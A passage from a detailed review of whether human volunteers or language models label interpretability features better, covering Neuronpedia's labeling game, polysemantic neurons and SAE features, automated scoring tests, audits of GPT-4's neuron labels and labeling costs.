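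People's readings of features can be accurate enough to be useful when a task depends on what the features mean. Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that was supposed to identify professions but had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession matched perfectly in its training data. A person looked through the features it used and judged which were irrelevant to the task, and the researchers switched those off. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers had matched gender 87.4% of the time, and this fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

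Neuronpedia's players often named exact words rather than the topic, which seems to be the opposite of what ARENA's annotators tended to do. One player's comment connected "h/t", an abbreviation for "hat tip", with "hats off to", since neither refers to an actual hat. Another rejected a label and argued that the unit concerned particular features of a building, such as its story or condition.

Training probably doesn't explain this difference, because both groups came largely from the AI safety community. The tasks may explain more of it, since the players were trying to beat GPT-4's label and could test their guesses, whereas the ARENA annotators had to describe a feature and move on. Marks and colleagues also suspect that their instructions contributed to the error, and they suggest testing other versions. People can also notice a word without understanding its role. One player saw that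 a unit was highly active on periods but was "stumped" by the context.

Language models make both kinds of mistake. Llama 3.1 70B described the food feature in terms of prepositions and articles, the reverse of the ARENA error. GPT-4 has also mistaken spelling for meaning. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues gave it the same neuron with several prompts. Under one prompt it wrote "words ending in 'amy'", and under another "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because the examples included words such as "creamy". A comparison between people and GPT-4 therefore partly tests the prompt the researchers chose.

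*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) provides a rough check on whether models also favor meaning over grammar. It used GPT-4 to sort features into types such as semantic (what text is about) and syntactic (grammar). Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features from each layer. They disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of features overall and on 11% of those it had called semantic. By their standards, GPT-4 was no more likely to be wrong when it chose "semantic".

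Better instructions may reduce this error in models as well as people. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a newer method for explaining SAE features, includes a prompt for a language model that filters the data. The prompt tells the model to compare the grammatical function of the marked words as well as their meaning, and to be wary of vague descriptions such as "things" or "terms".

### Too few people, and no volunteers

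Jin and colleagues' 30 features are too few to detect a small difference in skill between labelers. If two labelers were equally good, one of them would still win on at least 18 of 30 features about 36% of the time. With 100 features, one would win on at least 60 only about 6% of the time, so a sample of that size is enough to detect a moderate difference.

The studies also have too few human labelers, which adding features doesn't fix. Choi and colleagues' results on 100 neurons measure only one expert's work. In their tryout, one of the four experts scored consistently higher than the rest, which suggests that experts differ. Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of the public to vary more than their researchers did. A study of volunteers would need many of them, because an average could hide a few who were much better than any model and many who were worse.

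A comparison of volunteers and language models would also need a better way to decide whose labels are right. Bills and colleagues made some progress on this with neuron puzzles, which are sets of examples with a known answer. The answer to one puzzle is a common idiom with a key word replaced. A grader can compare a label with the known answer without using a model to simulate activations. One person, Rajan Troll, provided the human baseline. Giving such puzzles to volunteers and to a language model would test accuracy more cleanly than most of the comparisons so far, although real neurons and features seldom have such clear answers.

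The studies also compared people's labels mostly with those of older models. All of these models except GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, came out in 2024 or earlier, and none of the comparisons included a newer labeling system such as *NeuronScope*. The contractors' win over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about what people could add now.

No published study appears to have compared volunteers' labels with those of a current model. The only large comparison involving volunteers is still the Neuronpedia game, in which half of the players' labels beat GPT-4's.

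## Who notices when a feature has several meanings?

Volunteers might still be useful if they notice extra meanings that language models miss. Neuronpedia's players raised the problem of neurons with several meanings in their first comments on the game in 2023. Neel Nanda wrote that neurons often mean many different things, and called this "a pretty insurmountable problem". He didn't think it ruined the idea of the site, but he suggested a button for reporting that a neuron looked like a "polysemantic mess". Another player had found neurons with two seemingly unrelated patterns, and guessed that other parts of the network used each pattern for a different purpose.

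### What the players proposed

Lin considered Nanda's button. He also suggested encouraging players to join meanings with "or", as in "cat or tomato or purple", or letting them vote for more than one label per neuron. A player suggested putting a vertical bar between the meanings, as in "the letter c in the middle of a word | names of towns near Berlin". Lin expected "or" to work just as well, since both parts would count toward the score.

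| Proposal | What it would record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A button for a "polysemantic mess" | That a player sees no single meaning | What the meanings are, and whether there are two or ten |
| One label joined by "or" | Every meaning the player found | Which meaning matters most, and which part of a low-scoring label is wrong |
| Separate labels with separate votes | How many players support each meaning | Whether two labels describe two meanings or one meaning in different words |

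Lin saw problems with both kinds of label. A neuron with five meanings would need a long "or" label, and players could list the same five meanings in 120 different orders. With separate labels, a player who agreed with two of them would need a way to vote for both. If "cat" had 12 votes and "tomato" had three, it would also be unclear whether tomatoes were a rarer meaning or a worse guess. Lin left the choice open at the time.

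The game's scoring gave players little reason to look for a second meaning. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and it is on for two unrelated words, each of which makes up 1% of the test text. A label that names only one of the words covers half of the neuron's activity. Even so, with a perfect simulator its score would be

*r* = √[(0.01 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.99)] ≈ 0.70

That is far above the average of about 0.15 for GPT-4's labels on GPT-2 XL. If the named word accounted for three quarters of the activity, the score would be 0.86. A player who found only half of the answer could easily beat GPT-4 and move on to the next puzzle.

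Players could also convince themselves that a feature had a single meaning. One player nearly gave up on their first puzzle, wondering whether the words had anything in common, then settled on "words that suggest the approach towards some sort of interpersonal resolution". This label may have been correct, but somebody might also invent one like it to connect unrelated examples.

### How machine labeling hides extra meanings

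Paulo and colleagues told the explainer in EleutherAI's pipeline not to list possible interpretations, which discourages labels with several parts. They also let it ignore uninformative examples. Short labels are easier to use, but an explainer that finds two unrelated meanings has to omit one or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

The detection test would not show which of these had happened. If a feature has two equally common meanings and its label describes one of them perfectly, the scorer would correctly reject all the inactive passages and accept half of the active ones, for a score of 0.75. EleutherAI's labels had a median detection score of about 0.74. A vague label for a feature with a single meaning could get the same score, so the median doesn't show that a typical feature has two meanings.

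An explainer can miss one of a feature's meanings if the examples it receives leave that meaning out. The label for EleutherAI's "buffer" feature included "buff" and "Buffy" only when the explainer also received weaker examples. In a detection test with 200 passages, the fuller label would cut the scorer's mistakes from 52 to 14.

A volunteer who saw only the top-activating examples would have had no more reason to think of Buffy than the explainer had. Like the explainer, players of Neuronpedia's game saw the top-activating examples, but in the advanced mode they could also test other text.

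For the food feature, the wider sample led to a low-scoring label about grammar. The weaker passages may have had a second meaning that the explainer missed, or no meaning at all. A person would have to read the passages to find out which, because either could produce a low score.

Even a wide sample can miss a rare meaning. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of the passages that activate a feature, a random sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one passage with that meaning, but only a 32% chance of including three or more. An explainer can easily dismiss a single odd passage as noise, especially when allowed to ignore uninformative examples.

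Across hundreds of features, the choice of examples made only a modest difference. Labels based on examples from every level of activation strength had median scores of 0.77 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for labels based on the strongest examples. Labels from the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages but worse at recognizing weakly active ones. Showing the explainer 60 examples instead of 40 did not improve the scores.

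### People can be misled by their examples too

People have made the same mistake with examples from too narrow a source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared the sentences that most activated the same BERT neurons in each of four datasets. The researchers read the sentences themselves and looked for patterns. A neuron could seem to respond to a single simple concept in one dataset and to something else in another.

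They found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. A person who looked at one dataset and found one pattern would therefore have missed more than half of them on average, with no obvious reason to doubt the answer.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to both recipes and court rulings, a dataset of legal documents will show only its response to rulings. They also traced the illusion to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text. They saw the same effect in linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't automatically solve the problem.

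The annotators were researchers, and they found the extra meanings by comparing datasets. This is evidence against relying on a careful reader to notice every meaning. A language model could make the same comparison if it had the same sentences.

### Labels with more than one part

Oikarinen and colleagues describe several kinds of label that researchers who study image models have developed for polysemantic neurons. One method, Compositional Explanations, searches for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat OR dog". It explains only a neuron's highest activations, so a later version divides the range of activations into five bands and finds a combination for each. Both versions depend on a collection of images in which somebody has already marked the concepts, so they can't name a concept that is missing from it.

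Linear Explanations, the method that did best with crowd workers, can show how strongly each concept activates a neuron relative to the others, which a label that joins concepts with "or" leaves out. The label "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts that a cat will activate the neuron two thirds as strongly as a dog. But the workers saw only labels with one concept, so their ratings are not evidence that people can judge combinations.

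*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) describes a method that sorts a neuron's examples into groups before a language model labels them. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation. A small model converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divides the excerpts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts, so it doesn't have to choose between meanings that the algorithm has already separated.

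PRISM always produces five labels, even for a neuron with one meaning, so the researchers measure how similar the five are and treat very different labels as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic. For example, OpenAI had marked one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an".

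Kopf and colleagues tested each label by comparing the neuron's activations on text generated to fit the label with its activations on unrelated text. The score is the chance that a generated text activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does, so a useless label should score about 0.5.

| Labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 |
| PRISM's five labels, averaged | 0.65 |
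| The best of PRISM's five labels | 0.85 |
| The best of five labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 |

The paper emphasizes the 0.85, but choosing the best of five labels raises any method's score. The best of five labels written for other neurons scored as well as OpenAI's label for the neuron being tested. PRISM's best label still beat that baseline easily, so the method usually finds at least one real pattern. But the average score of PRISM's five labels was only about the same as that of OpenAI's single label. If a neuron really had five meanings and PRISM had described them all correctly, all five labels should score well, so some of the five groups probably don't correspond to a real meaning.

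The multi-agent system in *NeuronScope* also writes a label for each meaning. Its first agent writes a description listing every plausible pattern, and the system then divides up that description instead of the examples. For selected layers, it found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

These figures count groups of phrases, and nobody checked whether each group was a separate meaning. If the first agent misses a meaning, the later ones have no phrase to recover it from. Testing and rewriting the labels raised their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, but the system does this only after fixing the number of meanings. The system does take examples from both conversations and web pages, which offers some protection against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described.

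Automated measures could also help people choose which neurons to inspect for several meanings. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each neuron of an image model by the average meaning of its strongest examples, as measured by a model such as CLIP. They found that about 30 examples gave a stable average. Averaging removes background details, but the average of cats and cars may not resemble either. SemanticLens therefore has a separate measure of polysemanticity, based on whether a neuron's examples form distinct clusters.

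### Mixed meanings in SAE features

Researchers developed SAEs partly so that each unit would have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues warned, however, that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to test Anthropic's claims about features. They reproduced the basic results but found that some features behaved unexpectedly.

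The title's example resembles the "buffer" feature. "Coffee" and "coffins" begin with the same four letters, so the feature may respond partly to spelling. Someone relying on the label "coffee" would not expect the feature to be active in a text about funerals.

Ronge and colleagues also had trouble telling features with similar themes apart. Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE in advance, and two of them can be nearly the same. A labeler may therefore encounter features that share a meaning, as well as single features with two meanings. Somebody who labels features one at a time could easily miss the overlap.

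A test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) suggests that mixed or shifting meanings are common. Llama 3.1 70B was given five passages that all activated the same feature, four at one level of strength and one at another, and had to find the odd one out. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, passages that activated it strongly or weakly would look alike, and the model would be right about 20% of the time by guessing.

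Llama was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest level and one from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the features could not be both on-off and monosemantic. If a feature instead had one meaning that comes in degrees, as a feature for anger might be more active on "furious" than on "annoyed", a strong passage should stand out among weak ones about as clearly as a weak passage among strong ones. But Llama did worse than guessing in that reversed test, at around 13%. The features came from SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, so the result may not apply to SAEs for larger models.

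Kopf and colleagues' results seem more favorable to SAEs. Of the four sets of units they studied, features from Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, had the most similar sets of five labels, which suggests fewer meanings per feature. But similar labels are weak evidence of a single meaning when they don't fit the feature, and even the best of the five scored only 0.54 on average, close to what a useless label would get. PRISM's way of choosing excerpts may partly explain the low score. If a feature is active in only 0.1% of excerpts, it will be inactive in nine tenths of the top 1%, so the algorithm will mostly be sorting irrelevant text.

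### How people and models compare

No published study appears to have tested whether people or language models are better at noticing that a unit has several meanings, though a few come close.

Paulo and Belrose took an odd-one-out test themselves, with 56 features and no labels. Each question showed four passages that activated a feature and one that did not, with some words highlighted in every passage. They identified the inactive passage 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four came from the strongest activations. The same features were generally easy or hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but Paulo and Belrose scored higher on most of them.

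This suggests that people were somewhat better at seeing what a feature's examples had in common. The comparison slightly favored them, because they could remember a feature from earlier questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet started afresh each time. It is also an old model now.

A good score on this test doesn't show that a feature has one meaning. Suppose a feature has two very clear and equally common meanings, A and B, and the four active passages are a random mix of the two.

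| Active passages | Chance of this mix | Can a perfect reader find the inactive one? |
|---|---|---|
| Four with the same meaning | 1/8 | Yes |
| Two with each meaning | 3/8 | Yes, because it is the only passage without a match |
| Three with one meaning, one with the other | 1/2 | Half the time, because two passages have no match |

The reader would be right 75% of the time overall, which is better than the authors' average across features. A polysemantic feature could therefore score higher than a monosemantic one with a subtle meaning. The researchers would have to ask the reader whether they had noticed both meanings.

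Kopf and colleagues did ask about multiple meanings, but they asked only one person, about six units. That person, a co-author, saw PRISM's five groups of excerpts for each unit without the machine's labels, labeled every group, and then rated how closely related the five were. The ratings correlated strongly with PRISM's own measure of polysemanticity.

Many of the person's labels agreed with Gemini's. For a neuron with varied meanings, both sets of labels included special occasions and US presidents, but the person's also included "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini's included recollection and personal experiences. For a unit about time, Gemini's usual label was "units of time" and the person's was "time measurements". Gemini's labels tended to describe the surrounding context as well, while the person's named only the concept.

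This shows that a person and a model can judge the same groups similarly. The clustering algorithm had already separated the excerpts, so this doesn't show whether either would have noticed the different meanings without help, which volunteers are supposed to do better.

A direct test would need units whose meanings are known in advance, such as the artificial image neurons in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), the MAIA paper. People and the model did nearly equally well on those neurons overall, but they could still differ on the ones with more than one meaning.

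Researchers could run a similar test on text by mixing examples from two well-understood features. One set might be half about cooking and half about contract law, while another might have 36 passages about cooking and four about law. Volunteers and current language models would see the same sets and list every meaning they found, without being told how many to expect. Some sets would need to contain only one meaning, because otherwise a labeler who reported several meanings for every set would get a perfect score for noticing them.

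## Can automated scores replace human judgment?

Most of the comparisons between people and models used a language model's score to decide whose labels were better. That works only if good labels reliably score higher than bad ones. Human judges could check whether people understand a label the way the scorer does, and they might catch errors that the score doesn't reflect.

### How closely scores agree with people

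Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages, with at least five passages per label. The four possible ratings ranged from the label being unrelated to the text to the label describing which tokens were active. The researchers averaged the ratings for each label and compared the averages with automated scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the labels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

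| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal (how much the label helps a model predict the passage) | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.69 means, roughly, that people and fuzzing would rank two labels in the same order about three times in four. Among the automated tests, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.73 with detection across 800 labels, while the correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable way to compare labeling methods over hundreds of features, but a good fuzzing score is only weak evidence that any one label is right.

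The raters were probably judging recall, because the four options make sense mainly for passages on which the feature is active. They would have had little chance to notice if a label also fit many passages on which the feature was inactive.

OpenAI made a similar check in 2023. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers worried that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that people couldn't follow, so they tested whether people preferred the higher-scoring labels and found that people did. But human evaluation also showed that the models were worse than people at simulating a neuron from its label, so some low scores may have been due to poor simulation rather than poor labels.

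Newer models agree with people more closely on some tasks. For *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model judged whether changing a feature's activation had a particular effect on the subject model's text. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of 191 texts, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 93%. However, the annotators could see the model's description of the effect, which may have influenced their answers. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated explanations without seeing the automated scores. One agreed with the scores on whether an explanation was plausible for 38 of the 40 features, and the other for 37.

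People and models agree most easily on obvious failures. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their strongest examples were. They checked some of the features by hand and agreed that about 10% deserved a 1, meaning no discernible pattern. They didn't check the grades from 2 to 5 because they found it hard to draw clear lines between them.

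### Scoring well without the label

A scorer may also pass a test without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. Each active example is a window of 17 tokens centered on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is always on the ninth token. A rule that ignored the label and relied on such cues had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect examples. The language models that had read the labels reached 0.838.

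Because this shortcut exists, a high score on these tests is not enough to show that the label was useful. The language models may not have used the shortcut, though, and they would have scored higher if they had used it fully. The shortcut may also raise scores without changing which features score best. A preregistered test found that one set of scores depended on how the passages had been cut, but it did not show that this changed the ranking of the features.

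### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

The most thorough test of OpenAI's labels is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit by Jing Huang and four colleagues. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. They then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL to see whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which they could check with a program instead.

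Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. On average, neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples that fit their labels, and half of the examples that activated them didn't fit. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, whose label mentioned four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

The audit counted any activation above zero, and labels usually fit weak activations less well, so recall would probably have been higher if it had counted only strong ones. The low threshold doesn't explain the low precision, though, because counting weak activations makes it easier for an example that matches the label to pass.

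These 300 labels all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy. Its correlation with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. Such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so simulation scores may still help separate good labels from terrible ones.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common in the test, the label's precision is 50%. OpenAI scored each label on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones will.

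The audit also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model used. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers replaced the activations of selected neurons with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Swapping neurons whose actual activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, so relevant neurons existed but choosing by label had missed them.

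Part of the problem may lie with neurons themselves. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, and they usually had to change hundreds. A correct label for one neuron might therefore be of little use to someone who wants to change the model's behavior.

### Simple checks that many scores fail

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the scores themselves. Its first example has six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates only on the three pets. The overlap score in the table is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

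| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap score ranks "pet" above all the other labels. Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

The researchers turned this into two checks. In the missing labels test, they erase about half of the positive entries from the correct record of which inputs show the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add as many false positive entries as there are correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on simulated neurons and on real neurons from image and language models. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of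 the tests. The table shows some of the results for real neurons.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |
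| Correlation on an ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including the overlap score, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across different thresholds. Correlation passes when researchers calculate it on an ordinary sample, but fails on OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. SASC and MAIA both use a measure close to the difference in average activation, so their scores may favor labels that are too narrow.

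Most of the failures involve rare concepts. EleutherAI's detection test, which uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, shows why. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label also fits an equal number of passages on which the feature is inactive. The label's precision is only 50%. But if the test uses 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the inactive ones will include an average of only 0.1 passages that fit the label, so a scorer that applies the label perfectly will average 0.9995 out of 1.

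The researchers also tested how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct labels they knew. Correlation on an ordinary sample was the most reliable, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The top-and-random version reached only 0.66.

Replacing the language model with people would not fix a bad measure. People who judge whether a label fits a neuron's top-activating images are measuring recall, which failed the extra labels test on every neuron. The crowd-rating method in *Beyond Top Activations* avoids this by using correlation across the neuron's whole range. A score must pass both checks, but it can still depend on a scorer that misreads the label.

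### Labels that fit several features

A label can accurately describe a feature and still fail to distinguish it from similar ones. Testing the label on random passages that don't activate the feature rarely reveals this problem. Paulo and colleagues suggest also using passages that activate similar features, and they cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish between such features.

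Ronge and colleagues tried something similar with five coffee features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The features' labels included "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that should suit it better than the other labels, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the café feature. After they adjusted for differences in scale, the intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists.

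This was a small test with hand-picked words, but individual features had similar problems. A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects on the model's output.

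Someone looking for the feature that makes a model talk about coffee could therefore choose the wrong one even if all the labels had high scores. A person who checked each label separately would probably approve most of them too.

### What a feature does to the output

All of these tests except the swapping experiment and the study of steered text concern when a unit is active. A label can describe that accurately and still give a false idea of what the unit does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

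A person who saw only the top-activating examples would miss that the feature pushes the model being studied toward "war", and a language model labeler would miss it for the same reason. The effect appears in the studied model's output, so reading a passage about rival companies more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

Intervention scoring, the method that Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests a label on this second question. The explainer sees ten prompts and the next tokens whose probability rises most when the researchers strengthen the feature, and it writes a label from those. The subject model then continues 30 other prompts, with and without the feature strengthened. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the text has more of. The score is

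*S* = average of log *p*(label | text with the feature strengthened) − average of log *p*(label | ordinary text)

If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the ordinary text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A useless label should score about 0.

Strengthening a feature enough can make the model repeat a single word, which would make almost any feature look easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only when strengthening them changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Real SAE features scored higher than features from a randomly initialized SAE, especially in later layers. One of the real features was the "reputation" feature, whose detection score was only 0.6.

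Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of giving GPT-4o mini the evidence for a label.

- **Input examples** are the usual passages that activate the feature.
- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most.
- **Token change** strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

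Every label went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. In the output test, GPT-4o mini read the label and three sets of text that the subject model had written, one with the labeled feature strengthened and two with random features strengthened. The label passed if GPT-4o mini picked the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

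The table gives the share of labels that passed for SAE features from one type of layer, the MLP layers, in two models.

| Evidence for the label | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 Small, input test | GPT-2 Small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input examples | 56% | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 6% | 38% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 6% | 37% |
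| All three kinds in one prompt | 63% | 52% | 50% | 37% |
| The three separate labels joined together | 39% | 56% | 24% | 37% |

Labels from input examples predicted when a feature was active much better than the other labels did. On the output test for GPT-2 Small, they did no better than guessing, and the other labels did only slightly better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found larger advantages for output-based labels elsewhere, though they call the output test fairly noisy. Labels from a prompt combining all three kinds of evidence had the best or nearly the best input scores, and their output scores were at least as good as those of labels from input examples.

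The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had both passed their tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, either one label was broader than the other or the two described different parts of the feature's role. For example, one feature's input label was "References to political events and milestones", while its output label was about days, weeks and months.

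Output-based labels can describe features that have no input examples for a volunteer to read. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and used the output evidence to write prompts that might activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from MLP layers.

People are not necessarily better than automated scores at judging outputs. Six graduate students rated how well labels described the inputs and effects of 100 features. Their ratings mostly followed the automated results, but they rated labels from vocabulary projection lower on effects than Gur-Arieh and colleagues expected. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to spot subtle changes across many texts.

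In a separate comparison, three graduate students did the output test, and GPT-4o mini qualified as a substitute for all three. The researchers say the model outperformed the students. But the statistical test gives the model an allowance because it is cheaper, so the result is better evidence that the model was an adequate replacement than that it was superior.

### Whether people make different mistakes

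People may still be useful if they make different mistakes from the scorer. Suppose the scorer is a language model that approves 20 out of 100 wrong labels. If a person also misses 20% of wrong labels, independently of the scorer, about four of the 100 will be missed by both. If a second language model makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, both will miss all 20.

Many automated tests use the same language model to write a label and to judge it. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, has one model write a label and then predict which passages activate the feature, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). EleutherAI usually used Llama 3.1 70B for both jobs. Changing the judge may not help much if the new model is closely related to the old one. *C²R* repeated its scoring with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores had correlations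 between 0.81 and 0.94. This shows that the scores are stable, but two models from the same company could easily share a mistake.

The similarity between the explainer and the scorer matters less than it might seem, because the scorer's predictions are compared with real activations. If both models incorrectly label a feature as responding to all pets, the scorer will predict activity on cats, and the score will fall because the feature is inactive on them.

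A mistake shared by the two models can go undetected in two ways. The test may lack the examples that would expose it, because neither model produced them. The models may also interpret a vague phrase in the same unusual way, so that the label works for them but misleads a human reader. No published study appears to have measured how often either happens.

The best evidence that people and models make different mistakes comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, in which Qwen accepted many features that three psychologists rejected. But the psychologists were experts, and untrained people might make more mistakes than a model, as well as different ones. The case for human judges is stronger if the labeling model might be untrustworthy, because a similar model would then be a poor check on it.

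### Experiments as the real check

The main reply is that tests on the subject model, rather than a person's or a model's opinion, should settle whether a label is right. Researchers can run the subject model on new text, or change the feature and see what happens. For this reason, Atkinson and Feucht call replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones the "gold standard".

Experiments expose errors that a reader could miss. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labeled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens, so counting its activations was enough to discredit the label. Another feature had a label that mentioned "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature was also active on "exposure" in a passage about photography. When the researchers suppressed it, the model avoided the word while explaining camera settings.

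Someone still has to turn the label into an experiment. In the audit of GPT-4's labels, GPT-3.5 chose the examples, and those the researchers checked were mostly valid. This suggests that a language model can do most of this work when the label is clear.

Many labels are too vague to test as written. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. Another label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron is inactive on question marks, the label is wrong if it means all sentence-ending punctuation but right if it means only periods. No experiment on the neuron can settle which reading is correct, because the uncertainty is in the wording. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. One Neuronpedia player had similarly guessed that many neurons were regular expressions. Until labels are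 that precise, a person or a model has to decide what each one means before anyone can test it.

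## What labeling costs, and which jobs are left for volunteers

Players of Neuronpedia's game wrote over 10,000 labels. By March 2025, according to Lin, the site held more than 50 million labels, so the players' share was about 0.02%. The site also held more than 60 million features from 11 models, which suggests that roughly 10 million features still had no label. A language model could label those for a few thousand dollars.

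### A budget for one million features

The table shows the estimated cost of labeling one million features and checking the results. The estimates are only illustrative because the prices come from different years and the tests differ in strictness. The prices for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Paulo and colleagues.

| Job | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B writes a million labels | $200 per million (2025) | $200 |
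| Llama 3.1 70B runs the detection test on all of them | $588 per 100,000 (2025) | $5,880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the same test | $5,500 per 100,000 (2025) | $55,000 |
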